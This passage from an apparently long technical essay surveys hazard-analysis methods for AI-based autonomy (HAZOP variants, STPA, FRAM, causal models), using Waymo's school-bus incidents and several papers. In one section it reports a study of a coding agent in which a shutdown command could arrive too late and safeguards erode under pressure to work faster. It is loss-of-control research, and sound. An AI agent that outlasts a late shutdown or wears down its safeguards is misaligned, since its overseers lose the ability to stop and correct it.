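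Analysts looking back at an incident can also settle on a cause too soon. *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), a March article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, announces a finding the NTSB had not made. The agency had published a preliminary account that included the assistant's wrong answer, and the article itself says further down that the agency has yet to determine the probable cause. An analyst who relied on the headline would train the assistants better but leave unchanged the wording of the question, the quality of the picture and the decision to ask at all.

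The Waymo incidents are useful here because their causes are partly on record. They don't establish that Waymo's cars are worse around school buses than people are. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of illegal passes of school buses in a school year, and officials say human drivers commit the vast majority. For an analyst, the software defect still differs from a careless driver because Waymo had installed it in about 3,000 cars.

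### Five defects and the safety case

The safety case uses the results of the hazard analysis, so defects in the analysis carry over into it. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti use the 4+1 principles of software safety to describe the remaining gaps in assuring AI-based autonomy. The same principles help to locate the defects in the school bus case.

Missing branches weaken the first principle, that engineers write a safety requirement for each way the software could contribute to a hazard, because engineers cannot write a requirement for a contribution that is not in the analysis. Waymo's fix in effect added a requirement that waiting for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way. A safety case without that requirement could have had excellent evidence for all its other requirements, and a reviewer who checked the evidence against them would have found nothing wrong. Missing branches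 also weaken the fourth principle, that engineers look for dangerous behaviour introduced by the design itself, such as the conflict between these two rules.

Wrongly assuming independence affects the "+1", the principle that confidence should match the software's contribution to risk. If Waymo's engineers had treated remote assistants as an independent backup, like the hard-wired system at Sizewell B, they could have accepted weaker evidence for the signal detector. The safety argument would then fail on mornings when the same glare or passing traffic misled both the detector and the assistant.

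A probability without a basis is harmful under the third principle, which requires evidence that the finished software meets its requirements. A requirement such as "fewer than 1 illegal pass in 10,000 stopped buses" looks precise, but the figure offered to support it may come from earlier releases or a team's guess. The safety case then contains a number where its writers should have admitted that they don't know the rate. People tend to reuse such numbers in other calculations, and readers of the final figure can't see how little evidence supports it. It would be better to record the doubt about the cause in the safety case, although this makes the argument harder to finish.

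Repairs aimed at the wrong cause are harder to recognise, because they may do exactly what their designers intended. Waymo reports that it validated its correction before releasing it. Even if the correction completely removed the conflict between waiting and clearing the way, the wrong answer on 12 January would still have sent the car past the bus. Evidence that one cause has been removed supports the claim that the software meets the new requirement, but the safety case needs the broader claim that cars wait for school buses.

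Two details suggest that the recall may not have covered every cause even in 2025. Waymo first said that the car in the Atlanta incident couldn't see the signals. The recall report describes a different problem, but dates the first known event to the day of that incident. Atlanta's schools also count nine violations since May 2025, more than three months before the August release. If any of the nine happened before that release, the recall's explanation can't account for it. Education Week doesn't give their dates, so the count is only a reason to investigate.

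As Waymo describes it, the correction also doesn't fix the wrong prediction. It stops the error from moving the car when a school bus has its signals on. That is a legitimate way to stop a fault from causing a failure, and may be the quickest. But if the software still sometimes wrongly predicts that a waiting car is in the way, the same error could affect the car's behaviour where no such rule overrides it.

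The last defect is that the analysts cannot tell when the search is complete. A HAZOP team finishes when it has filled its table by applying every guide word to every node. The fourth principle requires confidence that no dangerous behaviour remains, and a full table provides very little of that confidence.

Engineers do have a way to estimate what they have missed. Two teams search separately and compare their lists. If each finds 20 hazards and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

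20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40

Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. The method comes from counting animals by catching, marking and releasing them, and it works if each team's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the other team has found it. Engineers with similar training tend to find and overlook the same hazards, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out too low. If neither team knew that the August release had changed the predictions, the conflict would be on neither list and would barely affect the estimate. The method can therefore show that a search is incomplete, as it does here, but close agreement between the teams is weak evidence that nothing is left.

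### Adapting the old methods

A practitioner could reasonably reply that engineers should adapt a method from the chemical industry before using it on a driverless car. Engineers have adapted HAZOP before, for computer-controlled plants and for human factors. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted it for systems with learned components. They tried their method, HILLS, on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a learned object detector to find its dock.

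HILLS divides the analysis into three levels. The system level is close to an ordinary HAZOP. For example, if no data arrive from the camera, the vehicle takes no action and may drift with the current into an unsafe area. One remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.

The next level covers building the model, from collecting and labelling data to putting the model into use. People may mislabel images, which lowers the detector's accuracy, so the team adds a check on the labels. Qi and colleagues call a problem at this level a latent hazard, since a wrong label cannot directly cause a collision. The third level covers the inside of the model, where the nodes are layers or blocks of layers, and a block that extracts the wrong features from an image leads to wrong outputs. The method also adds guide words that analysts did not need for chemical plants, including "perturbed", for data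 that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label.

The middle level is an improvement. An ordinary HAZOP of the underwater vehicle would stop at "misclassification" as a cause, whereas a team using HILLS would also ask how the labels were produced. For the school bus, a node for deploying a new model might have led someone to ask which older features relied on the previous predictions. Waymo needed to ask that question in August 2025, and asking it requires no insight into the model's internal numbers.

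The innermost level adds much less. One of its entries gives "wrong outputs" as the latent hazard, an unsuitable training setting as the cause and explainable AI as the way to locate the problem. The cell is filled in, but the team can't tell from it which images will produce the wrong outputs or how often the vehicle will meet them. Engineers can't yet rely on explanation methods to provide this information.

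The weakest part of Qi and colleagues' method is connecting the levels. They suggest starting by matching guide words. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" at the level below share the word "no", so the team should consider whether one causes the other. This is a reasonable prompt for discussion, but a shared word is poor evidence of a causal link, and they concede that the approach works only in the ideal case where experts choose identical words. They also sketch a network of probabilities that would connect threats, causes and remedies. The probabilities are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from experts. Qi and colleagues describe using such networks in practice as an open challenge.

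HILLS also gives a team no way to know when to stop looking for hazards. Qi and colleagues suggest that a team can skip the innermost level once it has found and dealt with all hazards at the other levels, but to apply that rule, the team would already need a way to tell that it had found them all. Their trial on one vehicle shows that people can carry out the method and that it produces entries an ordinary HAZOP lacks, but the trial does not compare those entries with failures that later occurred.

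Khlaaf would discard more of the traditional techniques. She considers hardware techniques such as FMEA inapplicable to machine-learning models, partly because they focus on failing parts and miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole. The school bus case supports her view of FMEA, since the defect in the recall report was a conflict between two features that each worked as intended. Her objection is less convincing for fault trees. The inputs to an AND or OR gate need not be random failures, and NASA's handbook includes operators' mistakes and shared causes in its trees. An analyst who knows about a conflict between two rules can include it in a fault tree as easily as a broken valve.

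Khlaaf recommends broader frameworks, such as the US defence standard MIL-STD-882E, combined with a precise operational design domain. Defining the domain as, for example, "streets in Austin during term time, including stopped school buses" would help because an analyst can search it systematically. However, the broader frameworks still require analysts to estimate the likelihood of each hazard. In Khlaaf's example, a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others receives a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. This wide range reflects the lack of knowledge, but its upper end is a hundred times its lower end, and a company could justify very different precautions depending on which end it used.

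The practitioner's reply is therefore right about finding hazards but much weaker about measuring them. Guide words, trees and lists of parts make a team look at combinations it would otherwise have skipped, and the team can use them this way without knowing any probabilities. The adapted methods still have no natural place for a case where two features work as designed but give a car opposite instructions. Qi and colleagues name STPA, a method that starts with a system's commands instead of its parts, as a candidate for their own future work.

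## Hazard analysis built on control and interaction

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) routinely covers cases where two features work as designed but give a car opposite instructions, because the analyst does not start by asking which part has failed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace the method to an accident model that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In that model, a system is safe as long as its people and machines enforce certain constraints, such as "no car passes a school bus that is loading children". They may fail to do so, for example, because a part breaks, a command comes too late, or someone makes a decision using outdated information about the road.

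### Four steps at a school bus

The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected want to avoid, and with the hazards that could lead to them. For Waymo's cars in Austin, one loss is the death or injury of a child, and the hazard is a car that moves past a school bus with active signals. Another loss is the death of a patient whose ambulance arrives late, and the hazard is a car blocking the ambulance. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, such as that a car must not move past a school bus with active signals.

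The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, an organisation or an algorithm. Each has a process model, its picture of whatever it controls, and this picture can be wrong. The public record suggests a control structure with at least five controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Example of an unsafe control action |
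|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Stop, wait, move off | Sensors; the assistant's answers | Moves off while the bus's signals are active |
| Remote assistant | Answers that let a car proceed | Pictures from the car | Answers "No" while the signals are active |
| Fleet managers | Release software, suspend the service | Incident records, complaints, citations | Keep cars out during the school run after a release has made them pass buses |
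| School district | Instructions to bus drivers; requests to Waymo | Reports and video from its buses | Reports a pass weeks later |
| Regulator | Investigations, demands for information | Waymo's reports, complaints, the media | Closes an investigation before anyone has shown that the remedy works |

The district has less control than its row indicates. It commands its own drivers but could only ask Waymo to keep cars off the streets during the school run, and Waymo's cars were still driving there at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The people who watch children board the bus cannot command a car to stop.

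In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would be unsafe. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four types of unsafe control action: the controller does not give a command, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For example, withholding the command "move off" is unsafe when an ambulance needs the space, and giving it is unsafe when a school bus has its signals on. Giving it too early is unsafe if the signals have just turned off and a child is still crossing, and stopping halfway can leave the car across the ambulance's path.

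The conflict behind Waymo's recall fits this kind of analysis because the same bus can meet both the condition for moving off and the condition for staying stopped.

Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give the unsafe command. The analyst examines the controller's process model, its decision rules, the feedback it receives and what happens to the command afterwards.

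### Scenarios with nothing broken

One scenario is the defect in the recall, which STPA would call an error in the software's process model. If the model places the car in the bus's path, the rules lead the car to move off.

In another scenario, which is invented, a car stops near a bus that is flashing amber to warn that it is about to load. The software sends the remote assistant a picture and a question about whether the bus has active signals. The assistant correctly answers "No", because the red lights are still off in the picture, but they have come on by the time the answer reaches the car. This cannot have happened on 12 January, when the red lights were already flashing as the car stopped. The scenario is still a reason to make answers expire after a few seconds, or to have the software check the lights again before it acts on an answer.

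A third scenario concerns fleet management rather than driving. Fleet managers judge a software fix by the number of citations, see few, and keep the cars on the road during the school run. Everyone has followed procedure, but the managers lack feedback on how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed.

### When ordinary variation adds up

The answer in the amber-light example could arrive late without any unusual delay. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with harm that arises when several activities all vary within their normal range. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the analyst describes each activity by up to six aspects: its input, its output, the preconditions for starting, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its time limits. Two activities are linked when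 the output of one is, for example, the input or the control of the other.

For the activity "answer the car's question", the input is a picture and the output is a yes or no. A precondition is that a human assistant is free, the main resource is the assistant's attention, and company instructions control how the assistant decides. The analyst then asks how each activity varies on a normal day, and what happens when several activities are near the limits of their normal range at the same time.

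In an example with invented numbers, a picture takes 1 to 3 seconds to reach the assistant, which takes 2 to 6 seconds to answer, and the software takes 1 to 3 seconds to act. The total is usually about 8 seconds but can reach 12. If the bus flashes amber for 10 seconds and the car takes its picture at the start, a typical answer arrives in time, but in the slowest case the car moves 2 seconds after the lights turn red. A manager who reviewed any one of the three activities alone would find nothing to correct. A busy morning might also slow all three at once.

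An analyst using STPA can find the same late answer by asking about timing. FRAM also explains how the lateness builds up and how safeguards that once worked can weaken in ordinary use. Carlucci and colleagues applied both methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Using STPA, they found, for example, that a command to shut down the agent could come too late. Using FRAM, they traced how a series of reasonable adjustments, all made under the same pressure to work faster, could weaken several safeguards.

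FRAM depends on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how the work is supposed to go. The method also normally assumes that technology varies little while people vary a lot. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for an AI agent, and an analyst would also have to drop it for a learned detector.

### Extending the diagram to training and teams

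Most applications of STPA to learned components start after the component is finished. Of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, 29 modelled only the system in operation, and none analysed the component's internal structure. Their extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, treats the developers as controllers. It adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, and further loops for the layers of the network.

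They tried it on an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. One unsafe control action is a developer writing an incomplete reward function. For example, if the function penalised collisions but not needless hard braking, the trained system might brake violently on a clear motorway. An analyst who models only the finished car can record the wrong braking command, but the diagram will not link that command to the reward function.

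Analysing the loops inside the network adds little, as does the innermost level of the HAZOP variant HILLS. One entry concerns a gap between the model's estimate of an action's value and the true value, and the proposed requirements include more varied training data and replaying past experience during training. Developers often take these steps anyway, and taking them does not show whether the car will now brake correctly.

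Qi and colleagues rate STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but they publish no counts. DeepSTPA was also almost certain to rate higher, since every loop it adds brings more commands to examine. They rate its time and cost as high, and STPA's as low.

Rismani and colleagues study how teams work together, not the inside of the network. They analysed a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to dose insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For each they drew three control diagrams, covering stages such as data collection, model development and use. In the sepsis project, the people preparing the data could choose clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model would then learn to repeat that suspicion instead of anticipating it, much as the skin-lesion classifier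 learned from surgical ink.

Missing feedback between teams was a common scenario in all three cases. For instance, developers often train on data that another group collected earlier and have no way to tell that group about problems. Something similar may have happened with Waymo's August 2025 release if one team changed the predictions and another was responsible for the feature for priority vehicles, but the public record doesn't show how Waymo divides this work.

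Rismani and colleagues' version, called PHASE, is a step-by-step guide for people without training in safety engineering. The lead author carried out the analyses, and four people tested an early draft. The researchers did not compare PHASE with another method.

### A robot in the X-ray room

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and a method descended from HAZOP to the team's prototype robot, MammoBot. The robot has two arms that hold up patients too weak to keep still for a breast X-ray. Radiographers cannot hold the patient because of the radiation.

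The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives. They then applied SHARD to each step, using the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". They used STPA only for the actions of the radiographer and the patient. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it has settled, or approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins. A patient might move away before the arms have returned to rest. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from misreading what the robot was doing, even when every component was working.

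The analyses led to eight new safety requirements, three from SHARD alone, three from STPA alone and two from both. One requirement from SHARD was that the arms go into a low-force position after a fault, and one from STPA was that the system show clearly when an automated decision is still provisional. The team also refined all 19 existing requirements, ten because of SHARD alone, four because of STPA alone and five because of both.

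These numbers support using both methods, but they don't show which is better. The team had, in effect, told the STPA analysts to leave technical faults to SHARD, so little overlap was likely. The hazards also come from a model of the procedure, not from patients in a clinic.

### Do these methods find more?

The most direct test is an older experiment that did not involve AI. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each task. They wrote nine reports listing the software safety requirements they had found.

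| Method | Average share of reported requirements | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |

STPA yielded more requirements than either of the other two methods, and both differences were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

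Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements "recall", which usually means the proportion of everything there was to find. They divide by the number of requirements the students reported, and the three shares add up to 100%. If the groups reported 100 requirements for a system, about 44 came from STPA, whether the system needed 100 or 500. We also cannot tell from the figures how many requirements only STPA would have produced.

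Groups using STPA reported 36% more requirements than those using FMEA but took 23% longer, so some of the difference may reflect effort. The classification of requirement types came partly from a book by Leveson, so it may favour the kinds of problem that STPA is designed to find. Nobody tested whether meeting the extra requirements would have prevented an accident. The experiment makes it plausible that beginners write down more requirements with STPA. This is a modest finding, but it is better than most of the evidence.

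Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 case study on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA found hazards that a standard aerospace process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Leveson was one of the researchers. Her involvement doesn't make the hazards less real, but a team will probably get more out of a method it knows much better than the other.

There seems to be no good comparison of this kind for learned components. DeepSTPA's developers rated their own method, PHASE was not compared with another method, and the mammography team divided the work in advance. None of the three checked its listed hazards against later failures.

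### Analyses drafted by language models

STPA takes a lot of expert time, but language models can produce a first draft quickly and cheaply. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The analysis covered 20 kinds of stakeholder and 145 losses. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars and produced 1,159 hazards. It then helped the researchers merge these into 50, including the hazard that the app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. People still had to judge which hazards mattered, and the example was an illustration with no expert analysis for comparison.

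A long list of unsafe control actions can still have large gaps. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had five models analyse the same three systems: an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. All five models are well behind today's best, so the counts are a poor guide to what a current model would omit. But they do show that an engineer with only one draft can't tell whether it is thorough.

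Tetteh and colleagues' tool reduces omissions by taking part of the job away from the model. For every controller, command and type of unsafe action, it creates a slot that the model must fill or mark as not applicable, with a reason. With five controllers that have three commands each, the tool creates:

5 × 3 × 4 = 60 slots

The tool then automatically checks for missing entries and vague words such as "adequate", and compares cited standards with a reference list. It can also run several models and flag where they disagree. Two models may describe the same hazard in different words, so comparing their wording can understate how much they agree. When the researchers compared entries by meaning instead of shared words, measured agreement on most kinds of entry rose by 43 to 61 percentage points.

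The slots guarantee that the model analyses every command in the control structure, but the model also draws that structure. If it leaves out the remote assistant, there are no slots for the assistant's answers, and every check can still pass. When DeepSeek V3 broke off eight of its answers, the tool entered them as not applicable, which made the gaps look harmless. The tool also recorded the failures, but an engineer would have to read that record to find the problem. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers analyse the same systems, so they could not measure what all five models missed.

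*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes automated STPA in which the models work from one document. When the same model was queried repeatedly, recall rose quickly and then levelled off at around 92%. If each query independently found 80% of the items (an invented figure), two queries would find 96% and three more than 99%. The plateau at 92% therefore suggests that the queries keep missing the same items. The recall figure may also not account for hazards that the document's writers never thought of.

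Drafts may also omit the details that make an action unsafe. *SAFARI* (2026), an industrial benchmark for a different kind of hazard analysis used for cars, found that models often identified the main malfunction but left out the bend in the road, the slippery surface or the poor visibility. They also misjudged whether a driver could still avoid harm. In STPA, context is part of the definition of an unsafe control action, so "the car moves off" does not describe one unless the bus is included.

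The engineer who reviews the draft is supposed to catch all this. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote, but is more worried about the ones it leaves out. Siddique estimates that an engineer who starts from a draft spends 60% to 70% of the effort checking what is there, and warns that the engineer may doubt a hazard of their own because the model didn't mention it. The estimate and the accompanying equations are theoretical and not based on any experiment with safety engineers, though the physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output make the worry credible. Siddique's advice, which is easy to follow, is that engineers should write their own analysis first and then ask the model what they have missed.

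### What the diagram has to get right

STPA needs no model of how parts fail, which is an advantage for learned components because engineers often can't explain their errors. The constraint "do not move off while a school bus has its signals on" is worth enforcing whether the danger comes from a bad prediction, a wrong answer or something nobody has thought of. An analyst could have written it in July 2025 using a diagram that showed the whole driving software as one box.

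The analyst has to put the causal knowledge into the control structure instead. If the diagram had shown the software as a single box, the analyst would have had the constraint but no particular reason to suspect the feature that clears the way for priority vehicles, and testers would not have known to try it. Even a more detailed diagram might have stayed the same after the August release, because new predictions can leave the controllers, commands and feedback unchanged.

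In STPA, analysts ask what the controller believes, which is harder to answer when the controller is learned. A human assistant can explain what they thought the picture showed. An analyst who writes "the software believes that it is blocking the bus" is describing a calculation, and that description may not be enough to predict when the calculation will go wrong again. Rismani and colleagues make the related point that developers choose a model's architecture and data but do not control what it learns, which makes it hard to draw a useful boundary around the model itself.

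Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record each judgement so that others can challenge it. That defence is reasonable, but a finished STPA is still one team's analysis, so a safety case that cites it should include the control structure diagram as well as the list of hazards.

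A finished analysis also doesn't prove that the list is complete. Qi and colleagues, citing the STPA handbook, describe the four types of unsafe control action as complete, and it is hard to think of a fifth. But the number of contexts grows exponentially with the number of conditions, as it does when testing a detector. With ten yes-or-no conditions, the 60 slots above become 61,440, so analysts have to choose which combinations to consider based on what they already know.

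STPA also produces no probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because estimates from public information would have looked better founded than they were. Some engineers would add that ranking matters less if the design can rule a hazard out. They would be right about the conflict between waiting and clearing the way, since a rule that gives the school bus priority has little downside.

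The remote assistant is a harder case. Waymo could forbid assistants from releasing a car that has stopped for a school bus, a rule that would have kept the car stopped on 12 January. But under that rule, a car that mistook a parked, empty bus for a loading one might block the street until someone came to fetch it, and stationary robotaxis in San Francisco have delayed an ambulance and fire crews. The analyst can list both hazards in the first step and trace them to the same command. To decide whether to allow such releases, Waymo would need to know how often assistants release cars rightly and wrongly.

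## Causal models of the system and its surroundings

Waymo could search its driving logs to find out how often remote assistants correctly and incorrectly let cars proceed. Suppose the logs showed that cars illegally passed school buses more often when they had sent an assistant a question than when they had not. The assistants might still be helping, because the software presumably sends questions about the harder scenes, where the cars would have made more mistakes without help. A fair comparison would compare the same scenes with and without an assistant.

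Several research groups want engineers to write down what they know about causes in an explicit model and use it to calculate such comparisons. Burton traces causes inside the learned component, whereas these models also cover the weather, the traffic and the rest of the vehicle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl contributed most to the mathematics, which economists and medical researchers used long before safety engineers did. A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations used to calculate what would happen if someone changed one variable from outside. Each equation relates a variable to its direct causes and a random term, which represents everything the model leaves out.

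### A dirty camera that looks safe

Suppose a fleet drives half of its kilometres in rain. Rain often degrades the cars' cameras, but it also slows the traffic, which makes hazardous events rarer. The numbers are invented:

| Weather | Share of distance with a degraded camera | Events per 10,000 km, clear camera | Events per 10,000 km, degraded camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Dry | 10% | 3 | 6 |

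As a structural causal model, this takes three equations:

weather = rain or dry, with equal probability

camera = degraded with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.1 when dry

events = (1 in rain, 3 when dry) × (2 if the camera is degraded, 1 if it is clear)

An engineer who sorts the logs by camera state alone is mostly comparing rainy driving with dry driving. Nine-tenths of the distance with a degraded camera is rainy, against one-tenth of the distance with a clear one:

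Degraded: (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 6) = 2.4

Clear: (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 3) = 2.8

Degradation looks slightly safer, although it doubles the risk in both kinds of weather. To find its effect, the engineer has to set the camera's state instead of observing it. In the model, that means deleting the second equation and writing "camera = degraded" in its place. The other two stay as they are, so half of the distance is still rainy:

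Degraded: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 6) = 4

Clear: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2

Pearl writes the act of setting a variable as "do". In general form, the two calculations differ only in their last term:

P(event | camera) = Σ P(event | camera, weather) × P(weather | camera)

P(event | do(camera)) = Σ P(event | camera, weather) × P(weather)

The sums run over rain and dry. Weather is a confounder here, a common cause of the camera's state and of the events.

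The difference could determine whether the company buys a lens cleaner. The fleet as a whole has 2.6 events per 10,000 km. An engineer relying on the logs would expect a perfect cleaner to raise that rate to 2.8, but the cleaner would lower it to 2.

The logs were enough to get this answer without smearing a lens on a public road, because they recorded the weather and the equations correctly described what causes what. Statisticians call a causal question identifiable when observations and a causal diagram together are enough to answer it, and Pearl's do-calculus gives the rules for working out whether it is identifiable.

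*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a camera-based detector's performance depends on the weather and on how bright objects are. The weather affects both brightness and detection, so detection is better in bright scenes even though brightness by itself makes it worse. If engineers follow the correlation and brighten the images before the detector processes them, the share of missed objects in the model rises from 5.5% to 5.66%. If they follow the causal analysis and aim for medium brightness, it falls to 5.39%. The probabilities are illustrative and the gain is small, but the example shows that a sensible reading of good data can lead to a harmful design change.

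Pearl also distinguishes a third kind of question, the counterfactual, which concerns a single event that has already happened, such as whether a car would have braked in time if its camera had been clear. Volvo asked such a question about the Tempe crash when it simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed. Answering counterfactual questions requires stronger assumptions. For example, if we assume that a degraded camera never prevents an event, the table of rates implies that half of the events that happen with a degraded camera would not have happened with a clear one. The table alone does not justify that assumption.

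### From lists to causal world models

Engineers usually begin with a list of operating conditions, and each richer kind of model lets them answer a question about the camera that the simpler ones could not:

| Model | What it adds | A question engineers can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| List of operating conditions | Limits, such as "no heavy rain" | May the car drive today? |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities that depend on each other | How risky is driving when the camera is degraded? |
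| Causal Bayesian network | Arrows that run from cause to effect | How much would a lens cleaner help? |
| Structural causal model | Equations for each variable, including chance | Would a clear camera have prevented this event? |

Many engineers organise the list as an ontology, a structured catalogue of things, their properties and the logical rules that connect them. An ontology of railway operation can include the rule that snow needs low temperatures. But as Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, it cannot express that summer is usually warmer than winter, because that is a matter of probability.

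A Bayesian network consists of a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The arrows do not have to run from cause to effect. An analyst could draw one from rain to the camera and record that 90% of rainy driving has a degraded camera, or draw it the other way and record that 90% of driving with a degraded camera is rainy. Both networks describe the same logs and give 2.4 events for a degraded camera. Only the network with the arrow from rain to the camera correctly predicts the effect of a lens cleaner, because cleaning a lens does not stop the rain. Koopmann and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, likewise stress that Bayesian networks and causal models use the same kind of diagram but that causal theory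 adds the do-calculus.

Gansch and colleagues compare a causal network with a fault tree for a car with two sensors. One sensor has trouble with small or hidden objects, the other with distant objects and dense traffic. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the network, dense traffic also hides objects, so it can weaken both sensors at once. A standard measure of a condition's importance is how much more often the whole system misses an object when that condition is present. For hidden objects, this increase is 3.36 in 10,000 in the fault tree and 4.39 in 10,000 in the network.

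Part of the higher figure, 4.39, is due to dense traffic, which tends to accompany hidden objects and also impairs the second sensor. Engineers can treat such a measure as the effect of a condition in a fault tree with independent causes, but not in a network with common causes, where Gansch and colleagues propose comparing the results of setting the condition to different values. For the camera, this means comparing 4 with 2. These sensors are also hypothetical, so the comparison demonstrates the method without testing it on a real car.

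Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose putting all of this into one machine-checkable model. A structural causal world model contains causal equations, probabilities and symbolic constraints, and describes the external and internal conditions under which the system can operate safely. For the camera, it might combine the three equations with a rule that a car must always be able to stop within the visible distance. Zou and colleagues intend engineers to use one such model for hazard analysis, requirements and monitoring in any safety-critical field. Their driving examples illustrate hazard analysis and the derivation of requirements. The examples show that engineers can apply the method, but it is still an open question whether they would find more hazards than a team using STPA.

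The term "world model" can be confusing because most AI researchers use it for a learned model that predicts what will happen next. Jie Zou explains how such a model differs from a causal one in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026). A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know how worsening visibility affects safety. A model that had learned the fleet's logs perfectly would predict fewer events for a degraded camera, because that pattern is in the logs.

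Feeding the car's own actions into a learned model only partly helps. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. Other drivers respond differently depending on whether the car waits, creeps forward or accelerates, but the data only record their response to what the car actually did. If cars accelerated mainly when oncoming drivers had already slowed down, a model trained on those turns could underestimate the danger of accelerating. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model can keep all the information it needs for its task and still lose a variable that matters for safety.

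### Requirements and tests

Engineers can use the arrows in a causal model to derive requirements. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a workflow for turning experts' general knowledge into specific requirements for a machine learning model and its data, and demonstrates it on an industrial fault detection system.

The rule about stopping within sight gives a simple example, again with invented numbers. Suppose a car with a degraded camera can see 40 metres, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road. Its speed v must satisfy:

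0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 5) ≤ 40

This allows about 64 km/h. But the causal model also has an arrow from rain to the tyres. If the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, the limit drops to about 51 km/h. A team that considered only the camera might write 64 km/h into the requirement, although 90% of driving with a degraded camera happens in rain.

The same diagram can also guide the choice of data. Dry driving with a degraded camera makes up only 5% of the fleet's distance but causes about 12% of the events. If a developer collected pictures from degraded cameras regardless of the weather, only one in ten would show dry conditions, so a sensible data requirement would set a minimum for dry-weather pictures.

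Wiesbrock uses a probabilistic model of a railway's operating conditions for testing. The tester draws test cases from the model in the proportions that trains will meet, and calculates in advance how many are needed to support a given accuracy at a given significance level. If the model includes the relevant condition, the tester can also reweight old results to match those proportions, as engineers could for the detector that fails in fog.

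### A car that parks itself

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives the most complete path from hazard analysis to a working monitor. Its case is automated valet parking, where the driver leaves the car at a handover point and the car drives itself to a free space. A learned object detector triggers the emergency brake. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

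The researchers first list the car's abilities and what each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the angle of the sun and the lighting. They then build a fault tree to trace one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, back to measurable conditions. They give each condition numerical limits, so "heavy rain" starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour.

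The next step is to turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network. Every event becomes a variable, and every gate becomes a table of probabilities, which experts fill in at first and can later refine with simulation data. Further variables describe the completeness of the training data, the detector's uncertainty about its output, and its test performance. While the car drives, the monitor enters the current weather, road type and speed, and the network returns a confidence score. Deciding how a monitor should respond to low confidence is a separate design problem.

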